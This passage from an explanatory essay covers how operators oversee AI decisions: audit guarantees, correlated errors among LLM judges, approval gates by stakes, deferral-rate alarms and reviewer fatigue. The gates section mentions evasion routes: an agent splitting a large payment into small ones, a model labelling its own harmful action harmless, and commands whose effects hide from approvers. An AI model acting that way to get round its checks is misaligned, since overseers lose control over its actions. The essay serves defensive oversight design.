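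Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors escaping review differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n},$$

where $n$ is the expected total number of errors. The proof assumes nothing about the confidence score, so a bad score leads to more reviews instead of more missed errors. But the limit is loose until the system has made many errors. If $\eta$ is 0.02 and $\gamma$ is 5%, it is 10 percentage points after 700 errors and 1 point after 7,000.

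The test used 7,040 chatbot responses to unsafe requests. Human raters had judged 30% of the responses unsafe. GPT-5.4 judged each response eight times, and the share of "safe" votes served as the confidence score. All three versions of the method came close to the target. On a smaller set that included attacks designed to defeat automated judges, two versions slightly exceeded it.

### Rare errors, late outcomes and unsettled answers

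Random audits seldom catch rare disasters. If one accepted case in 10,000 causes serious harm, an operator must audit about 30,000 accepted cases for a 95% chance of seeing one. For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a version of their method that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. With the same settings, that share could still exceed its target by 0.1 percentage points after 70,000 decisions, ten times the rate of harm in this example.

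Auditors can instead check more of the cases where a mistake would be serious, then weight the results by the size of each group. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) used this method to audit the labels on 1,400 tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. Reviewers who could not see the existing labels examined 90 tasks and changed two labels, a raw error rate of 2.2%. Both errors came from a heavily sampled group of 149 tasks, so weighting by group size lowered the estimate to 0.85%. The reviewers found no errors among 40 tasks labelled as free of problems, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 7.2%.

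Some errors show up only later. A lender may take a year to learn that it should have refused a loan. If system B handled 1,000 requests a day and outcomes took 30 days to arrive, it would accept 5,400 wrong answers before the first outcome arrived. By then the company may have replaced the model. An expert's early judgment is less reliable than the outcome, but it arrives in time to change the threshold.

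In other cases there is no agreed answer to audit against. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined 110 cases of defective code. Models from three families missed 57 of them across 20 readings. Two raters agreed that the written specification did not settle the correct value in 44 of those 57. The raters were not fully independent, since one was the AI agent that had run the study. A different model, using different criteria, later judged 38 of the 57 undetermined.

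When a specification does not cover a case, adding more auditors would not fix the gap. An operator can have two people judge the case separately and, if they disagree, record it as unsettled rather than right or wrong. Someone then has to decide what the rule should be.

### How a lost robot notices its mistake

Engineers can check a particle filter by comparing its predictions with new measurements. *Adapting the Number of Particles in Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (Elvira, Míguez and Djurić, 2015) proposed a way to do this while the filter runs. Before each measurement arrives, the software uses the particles to simulate several possible readings. It then ranks the real reading among them.

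If the filter is working well, the real reading is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With nine simulated readings there are ten places, so the real one has a one in 100,000 chance of ranking highest five times in a row. The effective sample size, as explained earlier, does not reveal this kind of failure.

Elvira, Miguez and Djurić (2019) prove in *On the performance of particle filters with adaptive number of particles* that if the ranks of the real readings among $K$ simulated ones are exactly uniform, the filter matches at least the first $K$ terms in a series that fully describes the correct posterior. A test with few simulated readings can therefore miss finer errors. The test also misses errors when the measurements can't distinguish the true state from the false one, as when the warehouse robot is moved to an identical aisle.

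To recover, the filter needs particles in new places. Thrun et al. (2005), in *Probabilistic robotics*, describe augmented Monte Carlo localisation, which adds random particles when recent measurements fit worse than usual. The software averages the particles' likelihoods before normalisation, which would hide a poor fit. From this average, $w_{\text{avg}}$, it updates a slow and a fast running average:

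$$w_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow w_{\text{slow}} + a_{\text{slow}}(w_{\text{avg}}-w_{\text{slow}}), \qquad w_{\text{fast}} \leftarrow w_{\text{fast}} + a_{\text{fast}}(w_{\text{avg}}-w_{\text{fast}}),$$

where $a_{\text{slow}}$ is much smaller than $a_{\text{fast}}$. During resampling, it replaces each particle with a random one with probability

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{w_{\text{fast}}}{w_{\text{slow}}}\right).$$

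If the slow average is 0.8 and the fast one drops to 0.2, about three quarters of the new particles will be at random positions. A particle that lands near the robot's true position fits the next readings well, so resampling copies it.

A poor fit can have other causes, such as unusual sensor noise or an obstacle not on the map. *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* (Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar, 2026) simulates a small drone with four distance sensors flying among moving obstacles. The table shows results for a square path in a 10-by-10-metre room.

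| Filter | Average error | Filter's own estimate of its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.3 cm | 3.9 cm |
| With random particles | 73.3 cm | 131.4 cm |
| With random particles, ignoring readings that look like obstacles | 5.2 cm | 5.0 cm |

The standard filter was overconfident. Adding random particles alone made the error much worse, because obstacles set off false alarms that scattered the particles. The large spread at least indicated that the estimate was unreliable. On an S-shaped path, however, the same filter had an error of 12.7 cm and estimated its uncertainty at only 3.8 cm.

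The combined method helped when the filter's estimate was badly wrong. In a simulation that suddenly moved the drone to another place, it recovered in 2.9 seconds, compared with 16.9 for the standard filter. But ignoring suspicious readings is also risky. When the estimate is badly wrong, correct readings look suspicious, and rejecting them all leaves no evidence of the error.

### The counterpart for an AI system

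Some AI agents also receive new measurements that can be used to check their predictions. A coding agent can record which tests should pass before it runs them, and software can compare this prediction with the results. In the household simulation described earlier, comparing the model's claim about the dropped mop with the simulator's record would have caught the confident error immediately. An operator could track the share of predictions that come true and investigate when the recent share falls well below the long-run share.

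The counterpart of a random particle is a hypothesis that the agent did not generate, such as another model's plan or a person's guess about what is wrong. This is harder to supply than a random position, which the software can draw from a map of every place the robot could be. Nobody has a list of every possible explanation for a software fault, and a random explanation would almost never be close to the truth.

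Many chatbot answers are not followed by a new measurement that could contradict them. For example, someone may ask for the safe dose of a drug and then leave the conversation. Asking the model again, as in the five-sample check, only produces another prediction, so the operator has to obtain the measurement by looking up the dose or auditing the answer.

### Using a second checker

A second checker can review answers at scale, but its value depends on which errors it misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%, and if their misses coincide, both miss 10%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

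$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two checkers each miss 10% of cases, the share that both miss is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.3, both miss 3.7% of cases, nearly four times the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when two models both got a legal question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer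 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

These percentages describe which wrong answer the models choose. A checker that only approves or rejects can fail without choosing the same wrong answer, so an operator also needs to know how often models err on the same cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Errors may overlap even more in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

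Adding more models helps little once their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on questions about how two sentences relate, with 100 human labels for each question. The panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. People also disagree about some of these questions, but Kohli attributes only a small part of the shortfall to shared difficulty. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, so no vote among them could have solved those 17, although a faulty answer key might explain some of the failures.

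A different kind of checker may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that ordinary language models used as judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of JEV, the judging model described earlier. Sending those cases to a language model would have corrected few of them.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But overlap can be low even when errors are correlated. If overlap means shared errors divided by all errors either model made, two independent checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%.

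Choosing checkers from different model families does not reliably prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using probes to read each model's verdict. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). With one kind of probe, both models accepted 8.9% of false statements in different-family pairs and 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another kind, the figures were 8.9% and 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would do better to test a particular pair on labelled cases than to rely on model family.

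Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no labels. The operator gives both checkers a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both statements, they share an error. But if they both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

A checker that uses different evidence from the model is more likely to make different mistakes. Running code, querying a database or weighing a parcel can contradict a claim that every language model rates as plausible. These checks work only for claims that can be tested this way, and each has its own errors. A language-model checker covers more claims but requires at least one extra call per case.

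### Gates based on stakes

An operator can require approval for certain actions, such as payments above a fixed amount or deletions from a live database, however confident the model is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, and lists flagging irreversible actions as another form of oversight.

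A model's confidence is a poor basis for the highest-stakes decisions because the required level is so hard to verify. Under Chow's cost rule, if a mistake costs 1,000,000 and a check costs 5, the model should act alone only if its confidence is above 0.999995. To certify an error rate that low with 95% statistical confidence, the operator would need about 600,000 labelled cases with no errors. A gate that always requires a check does not rely on the model's confidence, so the operator does not need this evidence.

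A gate that does not depend on the model's confidence requires the same number of checks however good the model becomes. A company that makes 40 large payments a day will need 40 checks a day, and urgent payments will have to wait. The company can make actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days, so that mistakes do less damage and fewer actions need checking.

Someone also has to identify the dangerous actions in advance. An overconfident model may label its own harmful action as harmless, so software should classify actions by fixed criteria, such as the payment amount or the folder affected. Even then, an agent could split one large payment into many small ones. A short command can also have large effects that its text doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of approving "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever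 code the script contains.

### When deferrals fall

A sudden fall in the deferral rate can suggest that a model has become overconfident. System A defers about 250 of every 1,000 requests. If the requests are independent and their mix is stable, that number will rarely fall below 210 by chance, so a drop to 60 after a model update would need an explanation.

An alarm triggered by a falling deferral rate resembles the comparison of fast and slow averages in augmented localisation, but it is weaker evidence of a problem. The robot's averages measure how well its beliefs fit new sensor readings, while the deferral rate depends only on the model's own confidence and the threshold. The rate could fall because the model has improved or because customers are asking easier questions. The sensible response to an alarm is to audit accepted cases, so each false alarm leads to one extra audit.

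A steady deferral rate provides little reassurance. If the company had used system B from the start, its rate would have been 6% all along. An operator who compares each week's rate with a running average can also miss a slow decline, because the average falls too. Comparing the weekly rate with the rate at the last audit avoids this. Separate rates for each type of request can reveal a fall in one type that the overall rate would hide if another type rose.

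### Reviewers who stop checking

Most of these checks rely on human reviewers, who also miss errors. System A sends 170 wrong answers to reviewers. If the reviewers miss 30% of these, 51 errors get through, more than the 30 among the accepted cases. An audit by the same reviewers would also underestimate system B's selective risk, putting it at about 13% instead of 19%. Gibbs and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the auditor is always right, so it doesn't cover audits that miss errors.

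Reviewers may become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who approve code written by AI agents. Over time, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of another agent, Devin. The rate rose for 65% of the reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points. Better code could explain rising approval, but the paper's analysis of reviewers' comments pointed to habituation. Approval rates alone don't show how many more defects got through.

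The number of approval requests also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. The reports can't show how often these habits are harmless, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

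*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. The second appears to provide more oversight, but its reviewer may approve a malicious action out of habit. Attackers could exploit this. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that scrutiny can weaken long before any failure reveals it. An operator can measure scrutiny by planting cases with known errors among the real ones and counting how many a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the estimated miss rate is 30%, though a sample that small leaves wide uncertainty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, having them regularly practise the work without AI, and leaving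 approvals to people who don't benefit from them. All of these measures take up time that the AI system was supposed to save.

### Why keep the confidence score

A confidence score is still useful for choosing which requests people review when they can't review them all. If they review 250 of the 1,000 requests at random, they will see about 50 of the 200 errors. If they review the 250 that system A deferred, they will see 170. Even system B's weak signal helps a little, because its 60 deferred requests contain 20 errors, while a random 60 would contain about 12.

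Without a confidence signal, an operator has to check about 90% of all decisions to miss at most 10% of errors. In Gibbs and colleagues' experiments, an informative score substantially reduced the number of checks needed, while random spot checks kept the share of missed errors near the target.

An operator can combine the checks by applying the stakes gate first, using confidence to sort the remaining cases, and auditing a random sample of those the system accepts. The sample should include cases with the highest confidence. Excluding them would save some effort but leave the most confident errors unexamined.
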